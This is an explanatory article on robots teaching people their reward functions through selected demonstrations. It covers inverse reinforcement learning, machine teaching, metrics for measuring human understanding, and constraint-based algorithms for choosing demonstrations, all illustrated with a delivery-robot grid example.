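# How a robot can teach people its reward function by demonstration

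## What it means for a robot to teach its reward function

Teaching a reward function by demonstration makes a robot more predictable. The reward function is the score that the robot acts to maximise. The people who ride in the robot or work beside it do not know what goes into that score, so the robot shows them examples of its behaviour, chosen to help them work it out. This research spans human-robot interaction and explainable AI, and it borrows a good deal from the theory of teaching.

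*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) motivates the problem with the example of a passenger in a self-driving car that must change lanes quickly to make a right turn. Another car is in the way, and speeding up to merge in front of it would be unsafe, so the self-driving car brakes suddenly and merges behind it. This may frighten a passenger who did not expect it. A passenger who knew that the car gives safety far more weight than efficiency would have expected the braking, even without having watched the car merge before.

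Passengers learn this by riding along, but slowly. On a highway with no other cars nearby, a cautious car and an aggressive one both hold the speed limit and keep to their lane, so a passenger can ride for hours without learning anything about how the car merges. Passengers could learn much faster from a few well-chosen traffic situations.

### The reward function of a delivery robot

Researchers usually describe the robot's task as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice. The *state* describes the world at a given moment, including where the robot is, whether it has picked up its package, and where the obstacles are. The robot takes an *action*, such as moving one cell up, and a transition rule gives the next state. The reward function scores each step, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 can make later rewards count for less. A *policy* is the robot's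 rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects the highest total reward. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run. A *demonstration* is a trajectory that a person watches to learn about the reward.

A *feature* is a measurable aspect of behaviour that the reward counts. Most of the work on teaching rewards assumes a linear reward function,

R = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … ,

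where φ lists the amounts of each feature in a step and w lists the *reward weights*, the numbers that say how much each feature adds or subtracts. The total for a trajectory is then the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight.

The following sections use a running example from Lee's (2024) doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*. A robot must deliver a package to a destination on a small grid. Its reward depends on three features: crossing mud, recharging the battery at a station, and taking an action, with weights in the proportion −3, +3.5 and −1. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) used a similar robot on a four-by-three grid, with six actions (the four moves, picking up and dropping). Participants in that study saw yellow squares instead of mud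 and green hexagons instead of recharge stations, so that they could not rely on what they already thought about mud.

Given the weights, one can choose a route by adding up the rewards along each option. The table does this for five cases in which the direct route takes three steps. It leaves out discounting, as well as picking up and dropping, which change the total by the same amount on every route.

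| Situation | Direct route | Alternative | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mud patch on the direct route, two extra steps to go round | −3 − 3 = −6 | −5 | Goes round |
| A band of mud one cell thick, four extra steps to go round | −3 − 3 = −6 | −7 | Crosses the mud |
| A recharge station that adds two steps | −3 | −5 + 3.5 = −1.5 | Recharges |
| A recharge station that adds four steps | −3 | −7 + 3.5 = −3.5 | Goes straight on |
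| A recharge station on a route of equal length with one mud patch | −3 | −3 − 3 + 3.5 = −2.5 | Crosses the mud to recharge |

The second and fifth cases follow from the same three numbers, but a person who had only seen the robot go around a patch of mud might well call them mistakes.

The best route depends only on the proportions between the weights. Multiplying all three weights by ten multiplies every route's total by ten, so the same route is still best. Lee therefore scales the weight vector to length one, which here gives about −0.64, 0.74 and −0.21.

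The robot teaches its reward function rather than teaching its policy directly because each new map brings a new set of states and hence a new policy, while the reward stays the same. Lee calls such a family of maps, with shared actions, reward and discount factor, a *domain*. Memorising the robot's moves on one map teaches a person only one policy, but a person who understands the reward weights can in principle work out the policy for any map in the domain.

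### Inference in one direction, choice of evidence in the other

Computer scientists first studied this inference problem with the roles reversed. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) recovers a reward function from observed behaviour, assuming the behaviour maximises it. Ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, starts with a reward function and looks for good behaviour. If the delivery robot takes two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud, an IRL algorithm infers that the penalty for crossing the mud is at least as large as the penalty for two steps, because otherwise the robot would have gone straight through.

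*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out the problem and its main difficulty, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. In the trivial case, every weight is zero, so all routes score the same and anything the robot does is optimal. The sensible alternatives cause more trouble in practice. For example, the two-step detour fits a mud penalty of five steps as well as it fits one of fifty.

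In most applications of IRL, a machine infers a reward function from a person's demonstrations. In the passenger's case, the robot has the reward function and the person has to infer it. There is some reason to think people are suited to this. Ho and colleagues (2016) note in *Showing versus Doing* that researchers have used IRL and the related idea of inverse planning to model theory of mind, the human capacity to infer other people's beliefs and desires from their actions.

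Reversing the roles also lets the robot choose what evidence a person sees, whereas an ordinary IRL algorithm mostly learns from whatever behaviour it finds. Even a toy world offers many demonstrations to choose from. Lee counted 25,600 in one version of the delivery domain, which vary with where the robot, the package, the mud and the recharge station start out, and most people would tire after watching a dozen.

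Choosing good demonstrations is a problem in *machine teaching*, the search for the examples that best lead a given learner to a target the teacher already knows. *Machine Teaching* (Zhu, 2015) presents it as the inverse of machine learning and as a possible aid to education and the training of personnel. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) shows the benefit of choosing examples well with a learner that must locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. Numbers below the threshold are labelled negative and the rest positive. The learner needs on the order of a thousand examples if they are drawn at random. It needs around ten if it can choose which numbers to ask about, because it can halve the remaining interval each time. A teacher who knows the threshold needs to give only two examples, one just below it and one just above.

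A teacher who already knows the answer may still need examples to teach it. Zhu and colleagues describe a geologist who knows exactly how to sort rocks into igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic but cannot transfer that knowledge directly to a student, and so picks rock samples that make the boundaries clear. Unlike the geologist, the delivery robot could simply state what it knows, because its reward function comes down to three numbers. Whether telling people the numbers works better than showing them behaviour is an empirical question, which a later section discusses.

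Machine teaching depends on the *learner model*, the teacher's assumption about how the learner updates after an example. Zhu and colleagues show this with a learner who must find the slope of a line through the origin. One point on the line is enough for a learner who fits the data exactly. A learner whose method shrinks its estimates towards zero would infer too shallow a slope from the same point, so the teacher has to place the point off the line to compensate. The teacher can look up the learning rule when the learner is software, but has to guess it when the learner is a person.

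### From teaching algorithms to teaching people

*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) introduced the idea of choosing demonstrations for an IRL learner. Cakmak and Lopes say that the formal study of teaching had until then dealt only with classification. In their example, an agent likes to travel through green areas on its way to a target, and a teacher must choose where a demonstration starts. The route from one starting point reveals the preference for green areas, the route from another reveals only a preference between road lengths, and the route from a third reveals nothing. Their algorithm searches for the starting points that leave the least uncertainty about the reward weights. In simulated navigation tasks, an IRL learner given random starting points needed on average 16 times as many demonstrations on one map, and 8 times as many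 on another, to perform about as well as a learner given the algorithm's choices. All the demonstrations were optimal, so the difference came entirely from the choice of starting points.

Those learners were programs. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate Reward Functions*, a workshop abstract that preceded their driving study, Huang, Held and colleagues applied the method to people and pointed out that it has to change because a person will not carry out the inference exactly. Lee's thesis built on a later algorithm for teaching IRL programs with as few demonstrations as possible, and added ideas from education about how much a learner can take in at once. Narayan extends that framework by having people correct wrong demonstrations.

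### Knowing the weights, having the gist, predicting behaviour

In papers in this field, a person's "understanding" of the reward can mean three different things. The first is knowing the weights, such as that crossing mud is as bad as taking three steps and that a recharge makes up for three and a half. The second is a qualitative sense of the trade-offs, such as that the robot avoids mud but won't go far out of its way to do so. The third is being able to predict what the robot will do on a map the person has never seen. A person can have any one of these without the others.

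A person can know the weights and still predict the robot's behavior badly. Sanneman and Shah (2021) warn in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* that someone who understands every feature and weight may be unable to turn them into an optimal plan. Each row of the table above compares only two routes, and the fifth already takes some care to work out. A map with a wall, two patches of mud and a recharge station offers many more routes, and the person has to find the good ones before adding up their rewards.

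A person can also predict the robot's route correctly while being wrong about its reward function. Suppose they think each mud patch carries a penalty of 2.5 steps when the true figure is 3. All five rows of the table come out the same, so the error never shows on maps like these. It shows only in a case such as three mud patches in a row with a detour of eight steps. The true penalty for the mud is then 9, so the robot goes round, but the person calculates 7.5 and expects it to go through.

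A person who knows only the gist can predict what the robot will do in easy cases but not in close ones. "Avoids mud unless the detour is long" describes the robot accurately, but it doesn't specify whether four extra steps count as long. The gist may be enough for the car passenger. Huang and colleagues say that users need not write down the equation or assign the correct reward to a behaviour, so long as they have an implicit grasp of what drives the robot's behaviour. An engineer who has to certify where a delivery robot will and will not drive needs a more precise understanding.

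The choice between these aims changes the mathematics too. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reject the exact weights as a target, because infinitely many reward functions explain any optimal policy. They ask instead for the smallest set of demonstrations after which the learner's inferred weights ŵ lead to behaviour nearly as good as the teacher's. Their measure of the shortfall is

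Loss(w\*, ŵ) = w\*·(μ\* − μ̂),

where w\* holds the true weights, μ\* the expected feature totals when the robot follows its own optimal policy, and μ̂ the expected totals under the policy that is optimal for ŵ. Take a learner who believes mud costs five steps. Faced with the band of mud in the table, that learner would go round for a true score of −7 where the robot scores −6, a loss of 1. On a map without mud the same mistaken belief costs nothing. Lee's work combines the aims: the algorithm picks demonstrations for what they reveal about the weights, and the user studies then ask people to predict the robot's route.

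### What the usual set-up takes for granted

Nearly all of this work assumes that the person already knows the features. Lee's learners know everything about the delivery world except the weights. Huang and colleagues assume that the passenger knows which aspects of driving matter, and leave how to establish that common ground to future research. This is a strong assumption, because a person who has not realised that the green hexagon matters will attribute a detour towards it to something else, and the robot's model of what that person has learned will be wrong from then on.

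Cakmak and Lopes take the linear reward from Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which gives driving as an example of a task where it is hard to write down how to trade off the different things one wants. Brown and Niekum point out that the features can be nonlinear functions of the state, so a weighted sum of them can express very complicated preferences. But the teaching works only if people recognise the features, and they are least likely to recognise complicated ones. Lee therefore limits the methods to domains where the reward separates cleanly into features with an obvious meaning.

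Finally, the robot behaves optimally for its reward in every demonstration, and the person assumes that it does. Otherwise, the person cannot reliably infer the weights from the robot's behaviour. If a faulty planner sends the delivery robot on a needless detour, a careful observer will infer a preference that the robot does not have.

A further assumption is that people reason roughly as IRL does. They could instead imitate, learning which action goes with which situation without inferring the reward. A pure imitator who has watched the delivery robot go round one patch of mud will wrongly predict that it will go round the long band as well. Lee acknowledges that people might imitate but sets the possibility aside. Narayan sorted participants by learning style and found that those whose reasoning resembled IRL predicted the robots' behaviour best. Such reasoning may help, or people who are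 good at these puzzles may also tend to reason that way. The finding does imply that some participants learned differently.

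## Decide how the person's understanding will be tested

The lesson's designer should choose the test first, because the test determines which kind of understanding counts as success. Suppose one group of people reads the delivery robot's three weights, while another group watches the robot on five maps. If the test is to state the weights, the readers have the advantage because they can repeat what they just read. If the test is to predict the robot's route on a new map, the watchers have the advantage because they spent the lesson looking at routes, while the readers still have to work out a route from the weights. A researcher could therefore make either showing or stating look better by choosing the test that favors it, and may do so unintentionally if they choose the test after seeing people's answers.

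Another reason to choose the test maps before creating the lesson is that the designer has to keep them out of the pool that the teaching algorithm draws its demonstrations from.

### Four measures of understanding

Sanneman and Shah found no standard way to assess what people understand about a robot's reward, so they proposed using four measures together. Two cover features and weights, and two cover behaviour.

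In the *free response* measure, people say in their own words how they think the robot makes decisions, which factors it uses and how much each one matters. A researcher then codes each answer into a set of features, Fₕ, and a set of pairwise rankings of their weights, Wₕ. The robot's true features and rankings are Fᵣ and Wᵣ. The score is the number of items the two sides share, divided by the number of items that appear on either side:

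FR = |(Fₕ ∪ Wₕ) ∩ (Fᵣ ∪ Wᵣ)| ÷ |(Fₕ ∪ Wₕ) ∪ (Fᵣ ∪ Wᵣ)|

The delivery robot's reward function has six items to score. Three are features (mud, recharging and steps), and three are rankings. The weights are 3.5 for recharging, −1 for steps and −3 for mud, so recharging ranks above steps, recharging above mud, and steps above mud. If a participant writes that the robot "avoids the yellow squares, and cares more about that than about saving steps", the coder records two features, mud and steps, and one ranking, steps above mud. All three are right and three are missing, so the score is 3/6, or 0.5.

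A participant who lists all three features but has no idea of their weights also gets 0.5. In most studies in this field, participants learn the features before they see any demonstrations, so they could earn half the marks from the instructions alone.

For *feature selection*, people get a list of possible features, only some of which the robot uses. They pick the relevant ones and give each a weight. The formula is the same. Consider two people taking this test on the delivery robot:

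- Ana picks the three right features and gives them exactly the right weights, but she also picks "turning" and gives it −0.01. She has four features and six rankings. Six of those ten items are correct and she has missed nothing, so she scores 6/10, or 0.6.
- Ben picks only the three right features, and gives mud −50, recharging +1 and steps −1. His order is correct, so he scores 6/6, or 1.

Ben gets full marks because the formula uses only the order of the weights, even though he thinks the robot would walk 49 extra steps to avoid one patch of mud. Ana's mistake of including an unnecessary feature would hardly ever change a prediction, but she loses marks for each ranking of that feature against another.

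*Preference questions* show people several trajectories and ask which is best. With qₕ for the person's answers and qᵣ for the correct ones, the score is the share that the person gets right:

PE = |qₕ ∩ qᵣ| ÷ |qᵣ|

The five rows of the table in the previous section can serve as five questions, each with two routes to choose from. Ana gets all five right and scores 1. Ben correctly expects the robot to go round the single patch of mud and to ignore the recharge station that adds four steps. He is wrong about the band of mud, the recharge station that adds two steps, and the one beyond a patch of mud, so he scores 0.4. Someone who tossed a coin would average 0.5. Sanneman and Shah propose generating the questions with an algorithm that looks for the most informative ones, rather than using a fixed list like this one.

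*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) defines a related score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, for checking whether a reward function reflects what a human stakeholder wants. It measures how well the stakeholder's preferences between pairs of trajectories, including ties, match those implied by the reward function. The same calculation works for any two reward functions, so it could also compare the robot's weights with the weights a person thinks it has.

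The last of the four measures is the *best demonstration*. People produce the trajectory that they think is optimal given what they know of the reward. If ξ\* is the best trajectory, ξₕ the person's, and R the total reward, the score is

BD = 1 − (R(ξ\*) − R(ξₕ)) ÷ R(ξ\*)

The difference R(ξ\*) − R(ξₕ) is the *regret*, or how much less reward the person's trajectory earns than the best one. Sanneman and Shah divide it by the best trajectory's total reward because their other three measures run from 0 to 1. They then subtract the result from 1 so that a higher score means better understanding, as it does for the other measures. This lets them add the four scores together.

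### Why plain regret is safer

The best-demonstration formula works when the best total is well above zero. If the best route earns 10 and the person's route earns 8, the regret is 2 and the score is 0.8. But a robot that loses a point with every step often has a negative total even on its best route. Suppose the best route earns −10 and the person's route earns −12. The regret is again 2, but dividing it by −10 gives −0.2, so the person's route scores 1 − (−0.2) = 1.2, which is higher than the score of 1 for a perfect answer.

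| Best total | Person's total | Score by the formula | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.8 | 2 |
| −10 | −12 | 1.2 | 2 |
| −10 | −20 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | −3 | −6 | 3.5 |

The score is the person's total divided by the best total, so when the best total is negative, the score rises as the person does worse. The robot's best total is negative in all five cases from the previous section. A participant who sends the robot through the single patch of mud gets −6 where the robot gets −5, and so scores 1.2 despite the mistake. A best total close to zero causes a different problem, as the last row of the table shows. The robot recharges on a three-step route and earns 0.5, while a person who picks another three-step route without the recharge station earns −3, which gives a score of −6. If the best total were exactly zero, there would be no score at all. Dividing by the absolute value of the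 best total would fix the sign but not the problem with totals at or near zero.

Plain regret has neither fault. It is zero for a perfect route and positive for any other, whatever the sign of the totals. Adding the same amount to both totals, as picking up and dropping the package does, changes the ratio but not the regret. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) scored participants' routes by plain regret in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*.

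Regret is measured in units that depend on how the weights are scaled. With weights of −3, 3.5 and −1, a regret of 1 equals the penalty for one step. With the same weights scaled to length one, the penalty for a step is about 0.21. Regrets from two tasks with different rewards are therefore hard to compare. An average can also hide one large mistake among several perfect routes.

Regret also measures the size of a mistake but not its direction. Going through the single patch of mud gives a regret of one point, and so does going round the long band. The first mistake suggests that the person underestimates the mud penalty, and the second that they overestimate it. To correct the person, a teacher needs to look at the route itself.

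### Choosing a route and drawing one

Huang and colleagues showed passengers four trajectories in each of six traffic situations and asked which one best matched the simulated car's style. They did not ask for the car's five weights, which ranged from −64 for closeness to another vehicle to −0.1 for squared acceleration, and which nobody could be expected to write down. They also did not ask people to drive as the car would, because they reasoned that people can drive like themselves but find it harder to drive like someone else.

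Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how confident they were that each trajectory matched. Huang and colleagues combined the choice and the rating into a *signed confidence score*, which is the confidence rating, made negative if the choice was wrong. A wrong choice with a confidence of 6 scores −6, while one with a confidence of 2 scores only −2. They reasoned that a passenger who is wrong about the car is better off being unsure.

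With four options, a guesser is right a quarter of the time and averages minus half the stated confidence, which is −0.5 at a confidence of 1 and −3.5 at a confidence of 7. An average score of zero is therefore well above chance. The score also gives higher averages to people who are confident and usually right. Someone who gets all six situations right at a confidence of 3 averages 3, while someone who gets five right and one wrong at a confidence of 7 averages about 4.7. The share of correct choices is therefore worth reporting separately.

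The options in a multiple-choice test should look clearly different, because otherwise the test measures how well people see small differences. Huang and colleagues separated the wrong answers from the right one by requiring each wrong answer to score below a threshold under the car's true reward. Each set of four trajectories had two for each of two strategies, such as merging ahead of the other car and merging behind it, so a person had to know the car's strategy and also recognise how the car carried it out.

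On a small grid, people can supply the whole route. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) asked participants for the robot's best path on six unseen maps per task, then marked each answer as optimal or not. Guesses rarely succeed because the person has to find the route. The all-or-nothing mark treats a route that loses half a point the same as one that crosses every patch of mud, whereas regret distinguishes them. Unlike regret, though, the share of optimal routes means the same thing in every task.

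### Tests of weights and tests of behaviour

Sanneman and Shah add the scores for free response and feature selection to measure knowledge of the features, and the scores for preference questions and best demonstration to measure knowledge of behaviour. They then add the two totals to get an overall score. In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) tested four such metrics on people and ran a factor analysis, a statistical method for finding measures that rise and fall together. The analysis found two components, one for how similar a person's features and weights are to the robot's and one for how similar the resulting policies are.

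That is a good reason to report the two kinds of test separately. If we add the scores for feature selection and preference questions, Ana gets 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 and Ben gets 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. The totals are close, although Ana can predict the robot in all five cases and Ben in only two.

People can also do badly on the two kinds of test for different reasons. To draw the best route, a person needs a belief about the weights and enough planning to find the route that follows from it. Preference questions supply the routes, so the person only has to compare them. Feature selection needs no planning. Researchers therefore need both kinds of test to tell whether a participant struggled with the weights or only with predicting routes. If a participant gives good weights but draws bad routes, more information about the weights is unlikely to help, but practice at predicting routes might. If both are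 wrong, the lesson probably didn't teach the weights.

If there is room for only one test, it should be chosen to fit the person's job. The car passenger and the robot's co-worker need to anticipate behaviour, so they should be tested on predicting it. A person who will adjust the weights by hand needs to know their values, so a test of the weights makes sense, provided it covers their sizes as well as their order.

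### Test on situations the lesson did not show

A participant who has watched the robot go round one patch of mud can repeat that route on the same map from memory. Moving the patch to another corner helps little, because the rule "it always goes round mud" still gives the right answer. The test has to include a map where that rule fails, such as the one with the band of mud that takes four extra steps to avoid. Huang and colleagues did this with their six traffic situations, one for each of the two strategies in merging, braking and tailgating. A participant who believed the car always merged in front could get at most one of the two merging questions right.

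A test map that looks like the demonstrations can also give the answer away. For the tests during teaching, Lee and colleagues (2024) looked for maps that resembled the demonstrations as little as possible and contained distracting clutter. A participant then has to recognize the same trade-off without a familiar picture to help.

A new map can't test someone's understanding if every plausible set of weights leads to the same route. On a grid without mud or a recharge station, Ana, Ben and a beginner who assumes the robot likes short routes would all draw the same one. If none of the test maps has a recharge station, even a low average regret doesn't show what people believe about recharging. For each trade-off that matters to the person's job, the test therefore needs at least one map where the best route depends on that trade-off.

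### Why asking people whether they understand is not enough

The easiest test is to ask people whether they understand. In their 2024 study, Lee and colleagues asked participants, "Do you feel that you now understand the game strategy?" and had them answer on a five-point scale. But a person who has concluded that the robot always avoids mud may sincerely choose the top rating, because nothing in the lesson showed them what they missed. In that study, better predictions were not accompanied by higher ratings of understanding.

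Research on explanations of other AI systems supports the same conclusion. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared useful explanations with "placebic" ones, which have the form of an explanation but no useful content. ("The robot took this route because it was the best one" would be an example.) People found both equally satisfying, but those who received the useful explanations did significantly better on objective measures of understanding. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, also warns that perceived and actual understanding often differ, and describes testing actual understanding by asking people to predict a model's output.

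In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that ratings of confidence or understanding measure only users' opinions. They still see a place for ratings alongside objective measures, with good reason. Only participants can report that a lesson was tiring or frustrating, and a passenger who correctly predicts what the car will do may still be frightened if they don't trust their prediction. Confidence in a particular prediction is also more informative than a general feeling of understanding, because researchers can check it against the correct answer, as they do with the signed confidence score.

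## Work out what each demonstration says about the reward

Once the test maps are set aside, the robot has to pick its demonstrations from the remaining maps. To do that, it must calculate what a viewer could learn from each demonstration. In most of this research, it does so by comparing the demonstrated route with the other routes it could have taken.

### From a route to an inequality

Let μ be the list of feature totals along a route, in the order mud, recharging, steps. On the delivery map with one patch of mud, the direct route crosses mud once and takes three steps, so its totals are (1, 0, 3). The detour's totals are (0, 0, 5). Multiplying each total by its weight and adding the results gives the route's reward, w·μ.

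The robot takes the detour. If it always picks the best route, the detour must score at least as well as the direct route under the robot's weights:

w·μ(detour) ≥ w·μ(direct), which is the same as w·(μ(detour) − μ(direct)) ≥ 0.

The difference between the two lists is (−1, 0, 2), so the inequality becomes −w(mud) + 2w(step) ≥ 0. A viewer who doesn't know the weights can now rule out any that break it. For example, weights of −1 for mud and −1 for a step give 1 − 2 = −1, which breaks the inequality. The true weights give 3 − 2 = 1, so the viewer keeps them as a possibility.

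Researchers call this a *half-space constraint*. Each possible set of weights is a point in a space with one axis per feature, and the points where the expression equals zero form a flat plane through the origin. Weights on one side of the plane fit the demonstration, and those on the other side do not. Narayan treats each such constraint as a *knowledge component*, a single thing for the lesson to teach, such as a limit on the penalty for mud.

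One demonstration can give several constraints, one for each alternative route. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared demonstrations with other kinds of evidence in the reverse setting, where a person teaches a machine. With five pieces of evidence of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest set of possible weights, because a preference between two routes gives only one constraint. With unlimited evidence, preferences narrowed the set further than demonstrations did, because they can also rank two routes that are both worse than the best.

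A large map has too many routes to list, so the usual shortcut is to try each other action once at every point in the demonstration and follow the robot's optimal policy from there. Brown and Niekum cite *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* for the result that checking these single changes is enough for a whole policy, because a policy is optimal exactly when no such change would improve it in any state. For one demonstration, the shortcut can miss a route that a person would naturally think of, which matters for modelling human viewers.

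### Bounds on the cost of mud

Suppose the viewer already assumes that each step lowers the reward. We can then measure everything else in steps. Let r be the number of steps that are as bad as crossing mud once, so r = w(mud) ÷ w(step). For the delivery robot, r is 3.

The two-step detour gives r ≥ 2 but puts no upper limit on r.

In the demonstration with the band of mud, the robot crosses mud once rather than take four extra steps, which sets the upper limit, r ≤ 4. Lee and colleagues (2022) use this pair of demonstrations to explain why the second is a good one to show next. Someone who has just seen the robot avoid mud may well expect it to avoid the band too.

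The viewer now knows that r lies between 2 and 4 but can still make wrong predictions. For example, a viewer who believes that r is 2.5 would expect the robot to cross three patches of mud in a row rather than take an eight-step detour. Seeing the robot take the detour corrects this belief, because it shows that 3r ≥ 8, so r is at least 8/3, or about 2.67.

This makes the first demonstration redundant, since anyone who knows that r is at least 8/3 also knows that it is at least 2. (A person may still find the simpler demonstration a useful place to start.)

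It takes three crossings to improve on the first two demonstrations because a detour on a grid always adds an even number of steps. Every step away from the direct line needs a step back. With one crossing, the closest bounds to the true value of 3 are 2 and 4. With two crossings, four-step and eight-step detours give the same bounds, and a six-step detour ties with crossing. With three crossings, detours of eight and ten steps give bounds of 8/3 and 10/3.

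In general, a demonstration on a map with n crossings and a detour of d steps shows the viewer whether r is above or below d/n. The most informative demonstrations are therefore those where the robot only slightly prefers one route. The algorithm of Cakmak and Lopes found such places by itself. On a map with two kinds of terrain, it started the demonstration where the short route to the target, with a high penalty per step, was nearly as good as the long route with a low one.

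People don't usually find the best demonstrations. Cakmak and Lopes asked 80 people to choose demonstrations for an IRL program, and told half of them that a path is more informative when the alternatives to it are also good options. Of the 40 people who got this advice, 17 chose the best demonstrations, compared with 5 of the 40 who didn't. The advice significantly reduced the program's remaining uncertainty, in the statistical sense, in only one of the four tasks.

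### What a demonstration cannot show

On an empty map, the robot goes straight to its destination. A route with two extra steps differs from it only in the number of steps, so the constraint is that the step weight is not positive. A viewer who already assumes that the robot prefers short routes learns nothing from this. If the alternative has the same feature totals as the robot's route, the differences are all zero and the constraint becomes 0 ≥ 0, which holds for any weights.

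More demonstrations on the same map may not help. If the map has no recharge station, the robot could start from every cell and the viewer would still learn nothing about the reward for recharging. Larian and colleagues show that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. Their algorithm therefore chooses a set of informative environments first, then chooses the feedback within them. Learners taught this way had substantially lower regret in new environments than learners given the same amount of feedback spread uniformly.

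Some ambiguity remains however many maps the robot uses. Since the best route depends only on the proportions between the weights, demonstrations can reveal the weights only up to a positive scale, and the delivery robot has two ratios to teach instead of three numbers. (The scale has to be positive because a negative multiplier would turn the robot's best routes into its worst.)

So a demonstration can show how bad mud is only relative to another feature. As Lee and colleagues note, the demonstration has to involve at least two features, for example by showing how many steps the robot will take to avoid mud. Scaling the weight vector to length one fixes the scale of the weights and rules out the trivial answer in which every weight is zero.

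Someone can predict routes without knowing the scale of the weights, but an engineer who wants to add a new penalty needs to know it. A penalty of −1 for noise, for example, would be large next to weights of 0.3 and small next to weights of 30.

### The behaviour equivalence class

The *behaviour equivalence class* of a demonstration is the set of all weights under which the demonstrated route is optimal. These are the weights that satisfy all of the demonstration's constraints. The class for several demonstrations contains the weights that satisfy all of their constraints, so adding a demonstration can shrink the class but never enlarge it. The class of a policy is the set of all weights that make the policy optimal from every state.

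Brown and Niekum work out an example on a grid of two rows and three columns. The goal is in the top left corner, the cell next to it is grey, and the other cells are white. Starting from the top right corner, the robot takes two extra steps along the bottom row instead of going straight through the grey cell. Without discounting, this would show that the penalty for a grey cell is at least three times the penalty for a white one. With their discount factor of 0.9, the later steps of the detour count for less, and the figure falls to 1 + 0.9² + 0.9³ = 2.539.

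That one demonstration gives the same class as the whole policy, so an ideal learner needs no others. Another demonstration of the same policy, from a different start, shows only that grey is no better than white, so the two could have equal rewards.

The delivery robot's class also involves recharging. Let b be the number of extra steps that a recharge makes up for, so b = 3.5. For each of six demonstrations, the table lists the feature totals of the robot's route minus those of the alternative.

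| What the robot does | Difference (mud, recharging, steps) | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Goes round one patch of mud, for two extra steps | (−1, 0, 2) | r ≥ 2 |
| Crosses the band instead of taking four extra steps | (1, 0, −4) | r ≤ 4 |
| Avoids three crossings, for eight extra steps | (−3, 0, 8) | r ≥ 8/3 |
| Recharges, for two extra steps | (0, 1, 2) | b ≥ 2 |
| Ignores a recharge station that adds four steps | (0, −1, −4) | b ≤ 4 |
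| Crosses one patch of mud to recharge, on a route of equal length | (1, 1, 0) | b ≥ r |

Three of these constraints, r ≥ 8/3, b ≥ r and b ≤ 4, imply the rest. The first two imply that r and b are both at least 2, and the last two imply that r is at most 4. The class is therefore a triangle with corners (r, b) = (8/3, 8/3), (8/3, 4) and (4, 4).

Anyone whose beliefs fall inside the triangle will predict all six routes correctly but may still be wrong on a seventh map. Someone who believes that r is 3.9 and b is 3.95 expects the robot to take a ten-step detour around three mud crossings, because they think the crossings carry a total penalty of 11.7 steps. The true penalty is 9, so the robot goes through the mud. A lesson that narrows the weights as far as one pool of maps allows can therefore leave errors that show up only on other maps.

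### Choosing demonstrations by how much they rule out

The size of the class is a natural measure of what the viewer still doesn't know. Lee and colleagues fix the length of the weight vector, so the possible weights lie on the surface of a sphere, and they measure the area the class covers. A viewer who starts with no idea of the weights is left with about 7.4% of the sphere after seeing the two-step detour, which also shows that the robot wastes no steps. The band of mud reduces this to 3.5%, and the map with three crossings to 1.8%.

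Cakmak and Lopes's algorithm uses the same idea with volume instead of area. It draws random weights from a box and counts how many satisfy the constraints so far. It then adds the demonstration that rules out the most remaining weights, and repeats until the remaining share falls below a threshold. The algorithm is *greedy*, meaning it picks the best next demonstration without planning further ahead. Cakmak and Lopes prove that, when the policy has one optimal action in each state, the greedy choice achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best possible choice could.

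Brown and Niekum found three faults in this approach:

- The threshold has no natural value. If it is too low the algorithm never stops, and if it is too high the learner gets too few demonstrations. The right level differs from task to task.
- Estimating a volume by random sampling works badly when there are many features.
- A tie can make the volume zero too early. On the map with two crossings and a six-step detour, both routes are optimal for the delivery robot. If it demonstrates both, the viewer learns that r ≥ 3 and r ≤ 3, so r must be exactly 3. The remaining weights now lie on a flat sheet, which has no volume, so the algorithm stops. But the viewer still knows nothing about recharging.

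### Choosing demonstrations by covering the constraints

Brown and Niekum's own algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching, doesn't estimate volumes. It lists the constraints that define the policy's class and looks for a small set of demonstrations that together produce all of them. It works in five steps:

1. Calculate the robot's optimal policy and, for each action in each state, the feature totals that would follow from taking that action and then acting optimally.
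2. Turn the differences between those totals into constraints. Together, they define the class of the whole policy.
3. Remove duplicate and redundant constraints. To test a constraint, the algorithm takes it out and uses linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear inequalities, to check whether the others still enforce it. If they do, it stays out.
4. Generate a demonstration from every possible start, and note which of the remaining constraints each one produces.
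5. Pick the demonstration that covers the most constraints not yet covered, and repeat until none are left.

The fifth step is a version of the *set cover* problem, in which the goal is to cover every item on a list using as few of the available sets as possible. Here the items are constraints and each demonstration is a set.

For the delivery robot, the third step cuts the six constraints in the table to three. A seventh map, added to the pool, combines the three crossings and their eight-step detour with a recharge station that would add four steps to either route. The robot goes round the mud and ignores the station, which shows that r ≥ 8/3 and b ≤ 4. The algorithm picks this demonstration first because it covers two constraints. The demonstration where the robot crosses mud to recharge covers the third, so these two demonstrations show as much about the reward as all seven.

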